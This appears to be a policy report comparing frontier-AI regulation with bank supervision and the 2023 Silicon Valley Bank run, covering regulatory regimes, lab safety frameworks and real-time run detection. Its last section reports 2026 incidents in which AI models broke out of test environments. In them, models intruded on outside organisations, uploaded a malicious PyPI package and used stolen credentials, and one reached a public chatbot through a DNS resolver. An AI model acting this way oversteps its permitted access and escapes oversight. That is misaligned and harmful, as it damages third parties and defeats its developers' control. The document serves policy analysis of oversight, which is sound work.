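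The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares AI companies that pay for their own evaluation with the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to grade mortgage securities before the 2008 crisis, when shaky securities got top grades. It recommends that only money from outside the industry fund the definition of "safe". It also raises the question of whether a lab would have to open its models to the regulator. At present, companies grant access one release at a time, under nondisclosure agreements.

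The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that a private AI regulator would stay private. In 1934 Congress let the stock exchanges largely govern themselves, while the SEC kept its powers in reserve. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more control over the exchanges' rules and discipline. Courts also limit what private regulators can do alone. In a preliminary ruling, a federal appeals court found that FINRA, the private regulator of brokerages, probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the case. Blocking a model could do similar damage to its developer, so a private AI regulator might face the same limit.

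Cato would instead charter several specialist bodies, each under an agency that already works in its field. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. A federal center that already tests AI models would set a common minimum standard. This arrangement would use existing expertise, but the risk of a model evading its developer's control does not fall within any one field. Splitting responsibility among many officials also contributed to the problems at SVB.

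In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, Graham Steele (2026), a former Treasury official writing for the left-leaning Roosevelt Institute, argues that an industry body could be one part of AI regulation but never the whole. He worries about locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. Cato has very different politics but reaches a similar conclusion. It would let private experts write tests and run audits, but a decision to punish a company or block its model would stay with a public agency or need its prompt review. Thomas's design largely meets this objection, but only because the agency must approve every rule and can enforce the rules itself.

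### Relying on the laws that already exist

Lorica would by default apply existing law to AI, sector by sector. Fraud law, for example, already covers fraud committed with a chatbot. Medical product regulators would oversee AI in medicine, and bank regulators would oversee AI in lending. These officials understand the harm they are trying to prevent. Developers of harmless software would face no new paperwork.

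This works best once a model has reached customers in a particular industry, and does much less about a model that a company is still training. No hospital, bank or customer was involved when OpenAI's model got onto the internet in September, so no sector regulator had an obvious reason to be watching. Lorica recognizes this gap. He would require developers to monitor their internal models and report serious incidents, and he wants independent testers to have access to models that the public never sees. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that rules on each use of AI can be as burdensome as rules on models, because every business that adopts the technology has to comply.

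### What regulators can see and order now

The EU has the strongest legal powers over frontier developers. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under Articles 91 to 93, the Commission can demand documents, test the model and ask the developer to fix a breach or reduce a serious risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could begin using these powers in August 2026.

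These articles give the Commission discretion over its powers. A panel of independent scientists can send it a formal alert about a model, and the Commission then decides whether to use them. The Act also has nothing like the permanent teams that examine large American banks, so officials have to know what information to request.

The Code of Practice, which the EU published in July 2025, partly fills this gap. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each covered model. They also promise not to go ahead with a model if they judge its risks unacceptable. Meta refused to sign the Code.

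California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to stop a model. Gadinis notes that California registered inspectors in September 2026, and asks what standard they are supposed to apply, since no common one exists.

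New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027. It requires similar disclosures and creates an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, the agency that closed Signature Bank. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature originally passed would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's negotiated version dropped that ban.

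The US government has no AI regulator but has shown that it can stop a release. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's new models, which led the company to temporarily disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI made major changes to its Sol model at the government's request. *White House Weighs Regulator to Police AI Models* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that both companies called the measures excessive. Thomas reports that informal negotiations ended both sets of restrictions.

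Those complaints led the White House to discuss a regulator. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reprints Bloomberg's report that the administration was considering an independent body, with industry input, to vet models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan, under which the body would report to the SEC. 杨 notes in *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, a Chinese summary of the same report, that it was unclear how the body would test models. An earlier executive order had set out only a voluntary review.

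The plan appears to have stalled. In September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described him as still opposed to regulation. In early November Lorica treated rules for frontier labs as something a future Congress might take up.

The table compares these powers with those of SVB's supervisors and with Thomas's design.

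| Regime | What officials may see | What they may order | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision at SVB | Nearly anything inside the bank | Fixes, formal orders, closure | Only if reported capital fell too low, which it never did |
| EU AI Act | Documents on request, and the model itself | Fixes, restriction, withdrawal or recall, with fines for refusal | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories' full frameworks and model reports | Nothing beyond the Act | None for officials; signatories promise to hold back unacceptable models |
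| California SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports, summaries of internal risk assessments | Nothing directly; the attorney general can seek penalties in court | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar disclosures, reviewed by a dedicated office | Nothing directly; the attorney general can seek penalties | None |
| US federal government | Mostly what companies choose to share | Export controls on a model | None |
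| Thomas's proposed industry body | Developers' practices and models, including internal ones | Tests, stricter monitoring and, through the agency, suspension or large fines | Yes, with penalties for the body if it fails to enforce |

None of the regimes in force requires officials to act on a dangerous model. The duties fall on the companies, and the most specific ones come from documents the companies write themselves.

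### Safety frameworks as triggers

According to Gadinis, every major lab now publishes a safety framework that names the capabilities that would stop a launch. These thresholds resemble triggers in banking. If tests show that a model has one of these dangerous capabilities, the company must add safeguards or hold the model back. Unlike in banking, the company itself chooses the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and can rewrite the whole framework.

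Outsiders check some of this. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release, found a universal jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards that works on almost any request) and published the result. In spring 2026 four labs gave METR, an independent evaluator, a month of access to unreleased models. In both cases the companies chose to give the testers access.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for helping people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, but it added the safeguards because it could not rule this out. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risk when it launched ChatGPT agent that July. The new US rule for bank examiners, by contrast, generally requires them to show that serious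 harm is likely before they can call a practice unsafe. A standard that requires precautions when serious harm cannot be ruled out is much better suited to risks that nobody can measure well.

The same episode shows the weakness of the arrangement. About a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the threshold would trigger, so that the standard no longer required protection against some employees who already had access to the systems that handle the model's weights. The change may have been sensible, because defending against a skilled insider is very hard, but the company made it just as the standard was about to apply. Similarly, SVB changed the assumptions in its own risk measures twice in 2022, and each time the measured risk fell.

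Developers have also loosened their own commitments. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its central promise to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe in advance. Its leaders argued that it would not help anyone if Anthropic paused while less careful competitors carried on.

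An AI company has a legitimate reason not to stop alone, since it would lose ground to its rivals and might achieve little. A capital rule, by contrast, binds every bank at once. Thomas's first version of his proposal, published by Lawfare, starts from this collective action problem, in which each company would accept limits if the others did. The history of AI companies' frameworks suggests that a voluntary trigger is least reliable when it matters most, because that is when obeying it would put a company furthest behind its rivals.

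Still, companies have held back without being ordered to. In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that its most capable model was too dangerous for general release and gave it only to a small group of defensive cybersecurity partners, widening access in July after the federal government approved. OpenAI paused some training in September after its model reached the internet. Both decisions seem to have been matters of judgment more than the application of a fixed rule. They show that a developer's judgment can be cautious, at least when the danger is obvious and the press is paying attention.

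California's law makes the frameworks somewhat more binding. A developer that ignores its own published framework now breaks the law, and one that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But a company can still weaken a threshold and then release a model that would have crossed the old one, as long as it publishes its reasons. The rule would be stronger if a weaker threshold took effect only after a waiting period, so that a company could not weaken its framework and immediately release a finished model.

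Regulators could also take over the measuring, as they did for banks when they set the withdrawal assumptions in the liquidity coverage ratio. This is harder for AI because, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, there is no settled science of testing frontier models, models soon reach top scores on the standard tests, and a certificate may be out of date the next day if the model changes. Banning any model that scores above a fixed threshold would probably produce many false alarms at first and mean little a year later. A poor test would do much less harm if crossing the threshold instead required an outside official to review the model and give written reasons for letting it go ahead. The company would still write most of the evidence, so the official would need enough access to question it.

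### Sight without power, and power without sight

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors could see the bank's problems and had the power to intervene, but nothing made them do so in time. In California and New York, officials will learn about AI incidents and developers' internal risk assessments, but they cannot order a company to stop. If a report describes a model that the developer plainly cannot control, they can only publish, warn or sue over a paperwork breach. The reports are still worth having. SVB's growing losses were visible in public filings and nobody with influence acted on them, but a state office with a duty to read the reports is more likely to notice a problem than a busy investor.

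The federal government used export controls to take Anthropic's models offline quickly, but it has no permanent team inside AI companies and mostly sees what they choose to share. Officials with one severe tool and limited information will either hold back or use it clumsily. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency often held back in the years when closing a bank was almost its only option. The Commerce Department acted, then lifted its restrictions after informal negotiations, which taught companies that they can bargain over such decisions.

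The European Commission's position is the most like that of SVB's supervisors. It can see documents, test models and ask a developer to withdraw one, but no deadline or threshold requires it to decide. The remedies suggested for banks would work here without a new law on AI capabilities. For instance, the Commission could commit to answering every alert from its scientific panel in writing within a fixed time, naming the official who decided.

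Draft bills in Congress would shift the American balance between fixed rules and supervisory judgment. A House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, and *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes it as bipartisan. *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in exchange the draft would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. Senate negotiators went further in a September draft that would give developers a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and also override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

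The audits would give regulators more information, and the Senate bill's blocking power would give them more authority. But either bill could remove the state reporting rules the day it takes effect, while a new federal office would need months or years to hire people who can read an audit or test a model. SVB had a similar gap when it moved between supervisory teams, and its assets grew by about $50 billion before the new team was fully staffed.

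## Bank runs that take hours and the data supervisors had

Supervisors had years to act on SVB's weaknesses, but once depositors began to leave, the authorities had about a day. The measures examiners had been debating, such as a finding or a rating downgrade, take months to change how a bank operates. On March 9, 2023, the outcome depended on how soon officials learned of the withdrawals and how fast SVB could turn its bonds into cash.

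### The run, hour by hour

SVB announced its bond sale on the evening of Wednesday, March 8. The credit-rating agency Moody's downgraded SVB's parent company that night. Silvergate, a bank for cryptocurrency firms, had announced the same day that it was closing, which made depositors more nervous. On Thursday the parent company's shares fell 60%. Venture capital firms advised the start-ups they had funded to withdraw their money, and founders spread the news in group chats.

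The table follows Scott and Kortje (2025, *Lender of Last Resort*), who relied on official documents, the bank's accounts and press reports. Times are US Eastern, three hours ahead of California.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday evening | SVB announces the bond sale and its plan to raise capital |
| Thursday morning | SVB opens and begins paying requests, including those that arrived overnight |
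| Thursday, 3 p.m. | The Federal Reserve Board learns of the run, according to press reports |
| Thursday, 7 p.m. | The system for moving bonds to the Federal Reserve closes for the day |
| Thursday, close of business | Requests have reached $42 billion, and SVB's cash balance is about $958 million below zero |
| Thursday night to Friday morning | SVB tells supervisors to expect more than $100 billion in further withdrawals |
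| Friday, 11:15 a.m. | California closes the bank before it opens for business |

If customers withdrew the $42 billion over an eight-hour day, the bank was losing more than $5 billion an hour.

The economist Jonathan Rose's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (St. Louis Fed, 2023) compares this with earlier runs. Continental Illinois was around the eighth-largest US bank when depositors ran on it in 1984, and Washington Mutual was the sixth-largest in 2008. The hourly rates below are calculated from his figures, assuming eight-hour business days.

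| Bank | Run began | Insured share of deposits | Share withdrawn | Business days | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Illinois | May 1984 | 15% | 30% | 7 | 0.5% |
| Washington Mutual | September 2008 | 74% | 10% | 12 | 0.1% |
| SVB, March 9 only | March 2023 | 6% | 25% | 1 | 3.1% |
| SVB, with requests for March 10 | March 2023 | 6% | 87% | 2 | 5.4% |
| Signature | March 2023 | 10% | 20% | 1 | 2.5% |
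| First Republic | March 2023 | 32% | 57% | 5 to 10 | 0.7% to 1.4% |

On March 9 SVB lost deposits about six times as fast as Continental and 30 times as fast as Washington Mutual. This slightly understates the speed of the older runs, because their rates are averages over a week or more and their worst days were presumably faster. But even if Continental had lost half of the 30% of deposits it lost in a single day, SVB's first day would still have been much worse.

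### Why the money left so fast

Regulators blamed online banking, social media and a customer base of large depositors who knew one another.

Online banking is the weakest of these explanations for big companies, because they could already move money electronically in 1984. Continental gave its customers software that let them order transfers around the world from their own computer terminals. Irvine Sprague, an FDIC official at the time, recalled that the bank's lobby stayed calm while the wire room received one withdrawal order after another. Rose estimates that smartphones and online accounts save smaller depositors between a few hours and a day or two, and save large corporations very little time.

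This argument fits SVB a little less well than Rose implies. SVB's ten largest depositors averaged $1.3 billion each, but together they held only 8% of its deposits. Many of its other customers were start-ups, which are more like the small businesses that gained from online banking than like the corporations of 1984. Phones probably saved some of them several hours, which matters in a run that lasts a day.

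The best evidence on social media comes from *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson, Fox and colleagues, 2023). Banks discussed heavily on Twitter before the crisis lost 4.3 percentage points more of their stock market value during the run. They also lost more deposits that quarter if they had the usual weaknesses, such as many uninsured depositors. A burst of tweets about a bank predicted a fall in its share price over the following hours. The amount of attention mattered, but negative wording did not make the runs worse.

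These results are mostly about share prices, which are a poor guide to withdrawals. Of the 30 banks whose shares fell more than 20% in total, only nine suffered a run. The group chats were also private, so a study of tweets cannot measure them. In its 2023 review, the Federal Reserve thought social media had helped fuel the run on SVB, but Starling's 2026 review for the Fed found no evidence that it had. Twitter probably did more to spread fear to other banks than to start the run on SVB, whose depositors had quicker ways to warn each other.

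Connections among depositors best explain the speed of the 2023 runs. Continental's ten largest creditors supplied 9% of its funds, about the same share as SVB's top ten, so a few giant customers cannot explain why SVB's run was faster. But Continental's creditors came from many industries, and SVB's customers shared the same investors, who could advise dozens of companies to leave on the same morning. At Signature, where many depositors were cryptocurrency firms used to paying each other instantly, the run consisted of about 1,600 withdrawals averaging $11.6 million. Rose notes that better technology also contributed, and there are too few runs to separate the causes precisely.

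### What supervisors could see

All banks file public reports on their finances every quarter. SVB's last one before the run described its position on December 31, 2022, 68 days earlier. The Federal Reserve also collected a confidential liquidity report, which lists a bank's cash, bonds and expected payments in detail. The largest US banks file it every business day, but SVB filed it monthly, starting in January 2022.

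The Federal Reserve found that SVB would have filed this report monthly even under the rules in place before regulators loosened them in 2019. But the old rules would have required a monthly stress test instead of a quarterly one, and a weekly check on the bank's collateral, meaning the assets it could pledge for a loan.

The Federal Reserve also gathers weekly figures, as of each Wednesday, from a sample of banks. SVB made its announcement on a Wednesday evening and closed that Friday. That Wednesday's report would have described the bank just before the run, and the next would have come due five days after it closed.

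Supervisors would have learned little from daily reports before March 9. SVB's deposits had been falling for a year, from $198 billion in early 2022 to roughly $166 billion just before the run. The decline was worrying but slow, and supervisors already knew about it. The Federal Reserve's internal reports had covered rising interest rates and pressure on liquidity, but not the possibility that depositors might leave all at once.

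The economist Paul Kupiec (2023) argued in Senate testimony that SVB's precarious condition was obvious from its quarterly reports and that nobody needed its internal stress tests to see it. He is largely right about SVB, which was extreme on several measures at once. Quarterly reports are less helpful for predicting which of the many other banks with big bond losses or uninsured deposits will face a run, or when.

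### A 30-day rule and a two-day run

The 30-day horizon in the liquidity rules is supposed to give managers and supervisors time to fix a problem. SVB also had to include an overnight period in its own stress test, but only the 30-day result determined how much it had to hold in cash and liquid assets.

The full liquidity coverage ratio would not have required enough liquid assets either. By the Federal Reserve's estimate, SVB's 17.4% shortfall against it in February 2023 came to about $14 billion, so the requirement must have been about $80 billion. Customers asked for $42 billion on Thursday and were about to ask for $100 billion on Friday, so a fully compliant SVB would have had a little over half of what it needed. SVB would have passed the lighter version, which it was due to start meeting in late 2023, every month from March 2022 to February 2023.

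Regulators could change the 30-day liquidity rules to assume a larger outflow or a shorter period. But the rules also count government bonds as nearly equal to cash, and most of SVB's liquid assets were bonds. Selling them would have forced SVB to recognize its losses on them, and it could not have sold enough in an afternoon. How fast a bank can borrow against its bonds may matter more than how many it has.

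### How payment records revealed the runs

The Federal Reserve operates Fedwire, the main US system for large payments between banks. When a company moves its deposits to another bank, the money usually passes through Fedwire or through the Automated Clearing House, which handles smaller payments such as payroll. Fedwire records each payment's sender, recipient, amount and time. *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) used these records to identify the banks that suffered runs in March 2023.

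They began with the net amount that each bank received or lost each day. Large banks lose large sums on ordinary days, so they compared every bank with its own behavior over the previous year:

z = (today's net flow − the bank's average net flow) ÷ the standard deviation of its net flows

The standard deviation measures how much a bank's daily flows usually vary. Suppose a bank's payments in and out normally balance, with a standard deviation of $100 million. If a net $600 million flows out in a day, that is six standard deviations below normal, a z-score of −6. A score below −5 between March 9 and March 14 counted as a run.

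They also left out loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, government-sponsored lenders that many banks use for routine borrowing, because a bank in trouble often borrows from them immediately and the incoming loan would hide the withdrawals. To reduce false alarms, they ignored any bank that had scored below −5 in the previous year, and any whose loss followed an equally unusual inflow the day before.

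Researchers found runs at 22 banks. Five of the banks had a run on Friday, March 10, and 19 had one on Monday, March 13, including some that had runs on both days. Only SVB and Signature failed in those days, but some banks lost 10% of their assets in a day. According to Liberty Street Economics, the runs stopped on March 14 as abruptly as they had started.

The runs came from a small number of large depositors. On the days of the runs, the affected banks sent about three times as much money as normal, but only about 20% more payments. Flows through the Automated Clearing House, where withdrawals by ordinary households would mostly appear, hardly changed. Fedwire does not record which customer is behind each payment, so this is an inference from payment sizes, though a strong one. On Friday the money went mainly to banks with more than $250 billion in assets, which depositors may have considered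 too big for the government to let fail. In a June 2026 revision, Cipriani and colleagues add that some of the money left the banking system altogether.

Public information seems to have helped depositors run at the same time. Eighteen of the 22 banks that had runs were publicly traded, compared with fewer than 40% of the others, and most of Friday's withdrawals came after the FDIC announced that SVB had failed. Weak finances raised the risk of a run but did not determine which banks had one. Nine of the 22 were not in the worst tenth of banks for cash, capital, uninsured deposits or bond losses. Of the 602 banks without a run, 148 were in the worst tenth on one of these measures and another 37 on at least two.

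### What a live alarm could have done

The Federal Reserve already held these records, so it could in principle have run this test during the day. SVB's outflow on March 9 would almost certainly have triggered an alert, perhaps hours before the Board reportedly heard about the run.

Fewer than 0.2% of the daily scores in the year before the crisis were below −5, but across 663 banks that could mean one alarm on a typical day and more than 300 a year, unless officials ignored banks that had set off the alarm before. Most would be false alarms caused by an unusual but harmless payment. The test also covers only banks that send at least 30 Fedwire payments a day, about a fifth of those active in the system, because scores for the others would be unreliable.

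The harder question is what officials would have done with a few extra hours. A bank survives a run by finding cash. Cipriani and colleagues found that the banks that survived did so by borrowing and hardly sold any bonds. Nearly all of them borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks. Fewer used the Federal Reserve's discount window, but the top tenth of those borrowed more than a third of their assets. The banks could borrow only because they had collateral that a lender was ready to accept.

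### How SVB tried to borrow

SVB had plenty of bonds but had placed few of them where it could borrow against them. At the end of 2022 it had $5.3 billion of collateral available at the Federal Reserve, enough to cover about one hour of the withdrawals on March 9. It had another $25.9 billion at the Federal Home Loan Bank of San Francisco.

Scott and Kortje write that on Thursday SVB first asked the Home Loan Bank for a $20 billion loan. The Federal Reserve can create the money it lends, but a Home Loan Bank has to raise it by selling debt to investors, and it was too late in the business day to sell that much. SVB then asked the Home Loan Bank to send $20 billion of SVB's collateral to the Federal Reserve. The Home Loan Bank first had to recalculate how much collateral it needed to keep against SVB's existing loans, and it could not finish that day.

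SVB next asked BNY Mellon, the bank that held its government bonds, to move $20 billion of them to the Federal Reserve. BNY Mellon agreed to try, although the request arrived after its daily deadline. The transfer had to go through Fedwire, which closed to such transfers at 7 p.m. Eastern, and the Federal Reserve first required a small test transaction, which SVB had not made in advance. BNY Mellon could not complete the test in time, and the Federal Reserve declined to keep Fedwire open. The bonds arrived on Friday morning, when SVB was expecting withdrawals worth five times as much.

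SVB had also never registered for another Federal Reserve facility that lends cash against government bonds once a day. One reason, Scott and Kortje report, was that its examiners had indicated that access to the facility would not count toward its liquidity requirements, although the bonds themselves did.

Better preparation alone probably would not have saved the bank. SVB would have needed a loan of about $101 billion to pay everyone on Friday. Its held-to-maturity bonds were worth $76 billion at market prices at the end of 2022, and even their original cost, $91 billion, was less than the loan. The Federal Reserve would also have had to accept a large part of SVB's loans to start-ups, which are slow to value. Scott and Kortje argue that SVB was still solvent and that the Federal Reserve never explained why it thought the collateral insufficient. Their claim of solvency depends on counting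 the bonds at cost. By Tarullo's figures, SVB owed about $3 billion more than its assets were worth at market prices.

The other two failures also suggest that access to loans has limits. The Federal Reserve extended Fedwire's hours for Signature on March 10 and lent to it, but by Sunday Signature had $7.9 billion in pending withdrawal requests and only $3 billion to pay them. First Republic borrowed up to $109 billion from the discount window and survived for seven weeks, until the interest on its emergency loans exceeded what it earned on its assets. The delay was still useful because it gave officials time to arrange a sale to JPMorgan.

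### Changes and proposals since 2023

Within days, the Federal Reserve made it easier for banks to borrow. It stopped valuing government bonds at a discount when banks pledged them at the discount window, as Brookings' *What did the Fed do after Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* explains. It also opened a temporary program that lent against bonds at face value. Discount window loans rose from $4.6 billion on March 9 to $152.9 billion on March 15, according to the Richmond Fed.

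In July 2023 the banking agencies encouraged but did not require banks to include the discount window in their emergency plans, pledge collateral in advance and test the process from time to time. By the end of that year about 3,900 of 4,824 eligible institutions had signed up, but only 1,996 had pledged any collateral, a total of $2.6 trillion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve’s Discount Window*. Most banks as large as SVB had already been testing their access often, but many smaller banks had not, according to a Reuters analysis reprinted by Cyprus Mail as *Many small US banks not ready to borrow from Fed* (2023).

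In May 2024 Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that regulators were considering a firmer rule that would require larger banks to hold cash at the Federal Reserve, or collateral already pledged there, equal to some fraction of their uninsured deposits. Scott and Kortje focus on operations, recommending longer hours for the systems that move collateral, instant transfers, and better coordination between the Board in Washington and the regional Reserve Banks. They would also end the reliance on the Home Loan Banks as emergency lenders.

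Rose suggests in his St. Louis Fed essay that supervisors of large banks collect information on how likely depositors are to act alike, and use it in stress tests or in pricing deposit insurance. Supervisors could gather this slowly, since the investors a bank's customers have in common do not change from day to day. SVB's supervisors would have learned more from it than from a daily report of the bank's cash.

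Supervisors' shift since 2025 toward material financial risks may leave banks less prepared for a run. If a bank has never practiced taking out an emergency loan, that looks like a procedural weakness until the bank needs one. An examiner could argue that the lack of practice threatens the bank's survival, but she would have to do so while the bank was healthy.

### Cost, false alarms and authority

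A strict rule requiring banks to pledge collateral in advance would be expensive for the banks it is meant to protect. SVB had about $162 billion of uninsured deposits at the end of 2022. To cover all of them, it would have had to commit about 86% of its cash, bonds and loans, with the bonds valued at market prices and before any discount for risk. That would have made its business nearly impossible, though some people would count that in the rule's favor. Covering 40% of the deposits would have taken about $65 billion, enough to meet Thursday's withdrawals but not those expected on Friday. Banks also cannot use collateral pledged to the Federal Reserve to get cheaper loans from other lenders.

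More frequent reporting costs banks money, especially smaller ones without systems that can produce the figures overnight. Watching payment records would cost them nothing, since the Federal Reserve already has the data. But a false alarm can do harm if officials make an urgent call to a bank and word gets out. Banks with live information may also act on it in ways that make a run worse. The largest banks could see from incoming payments which banks deposits were leaving, and on Monday, March 13, the value of the payments they sent to the banks facing runs fell by about 30%.

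An accurate alarm helps only if someone who receives it can act. On March 9 the Home Loan Bank controlled one possible loan to Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve controlled another and the hours of the transfer system, and California's regulator had the power to close the bank. Officials guaranteed the uninsured deposits that Sunday, which required two-thirds votes of the boards of both the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, and then a decision by the Treasury secretary in consultation with the president.

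Officials can settle some of these questions in advance, and anyone hoping to stop an AI incident within hours would have to do the same. The Federal Reserve kept to Fedwire's closing time for SVB on Thursday and extended it for Signature on Friday. Scott and Kortje suspect that on Thursday there was too little time to coordinate an extension after the Board learned of the run. A standing instruction naming an official who could keep the system open for a bank in a run would have removed that delay without requiring any new data.

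## Finding and stopping an AI incident within hours

A bank run is hard to hide, and the Federal Reserve Board reportedly knew about SVB's on its first day. When an AI model breaks into someone else's computers, both the developer and the victim may fail to notice. Several such incidents came to light in 2026, mostly from tests of unreleased models. The companies took from 15 minutes to seven months to detect them.

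### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that thousands of agents (copies of a model that use software tools to carry out tasks) had found a way out and hundreds had joined the attack. OpenAI had discovered the attack the day before and moved to shut it down. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that, a month later, OpenAI said it could have reacted sooner.

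The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on July 23 the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had entered outside organizations' systems. It notified the organizations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

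That search missed a batch of records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR's independent review. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to read, and found no other incident as serious.

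Anthropic had a record of the January break-in for seven months before anyone read it. Similarly, in March 2023 the Federal Reserve held the payment records that would have revealed the run on SVB but was not checking them for runs.

All four incidents occurred in exercises in which a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a target computer. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and nobody intervened.

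In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Anthropic learned of the attack only when it reviewed its records in July.

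In the table, "not public" means that the companies have not published the time.

| Event in 2026 | Time until the developer noticed | Time until it stopped | When a government learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | About 7 months | Run ended without intervention | Not public |
| Three other Claude incidents, from April | Up to about 3 months | Runs ended without intervention | Not public |
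| OpenAI agent on an Australian Medicare statistics site, June | Not public | Not public | September |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, July | Found July 20; delay not public | OpenAI began shutting it down on discovery | Not public; general announcement July 21 |
| OpenAI model on the internet, September 20 | 15 minutes or less | Nearly 3 hours | Not public; general announcement September 25 |
| Flaws in PHP, October | Researchers' discovery date not public | Fixes released October 21 | Not public |

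The PHP case was different because no model acted on its own. Researchers using AI models found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. Word leaked before the fixes were ready, and the BBC and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's December postmortem. By October 26 attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, SC Media UK reported, but there were no reports of mass attacks. Website operators had a few days at most to install the fixes.

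In at least one case, a government learned of an incident early because its own staff were running the test. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during the institute's cybersecurity testing.

### The September escape at OpenAI

On September 20 OpenAI was training a model on a task that involved searching for information. The model's web traffic was supposed to go to an offline copy of the web. But the model could also reach a DNS resolver, a service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and it found a way to send questions through the resolver to a public chatbot.

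According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. An automatic shutdown should then have ended the run, but it failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

OpenAI already had a rule for such cases, which it announced in August. Staff have 30 minutes to confirm that an alert is a false alarm, or the company immediately halts the flagged process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. By that standard, the run should have ended within about 45 minutes of the escape, but it went on for about two hours longer.

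A time limit like this is meant to prevent the kind of delay seen at SVB by letting staff stop something without first proving that it is dangerous. But a limit works only if the shutdown works and someone checks that it has. The consequences in September were minor, but in the PyPI case one hour was long enough for 15 systems to install malicious code.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety argument had assumed the model could not reach the internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The monitoring worked, but the internet barrier and the automatic shutdown did not. OpenAI stopped the affected run and later paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1, after 11 days.

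It was OpenAI's second pause in less than three months. The first followed the Hugging Face attack and lasted two weeks. Kahn notes that the September escape came after the security improvements OpenAI announced in August. In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents.

### When a developer has to tell a government

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's voluntary Code of Practice now give frontier AI developers deadlines for reporting incidents. The EU AI Act itself requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the Code translates that into deadlines in days.

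| Rules | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for breaches of fundamental rights protections | The company becomes aware that its model was involved |
| California SB 53 | 15 days, to the state's emergency services office | The company discovers a "critical safety incident" |
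| California SB 53, urgent cases | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The company discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
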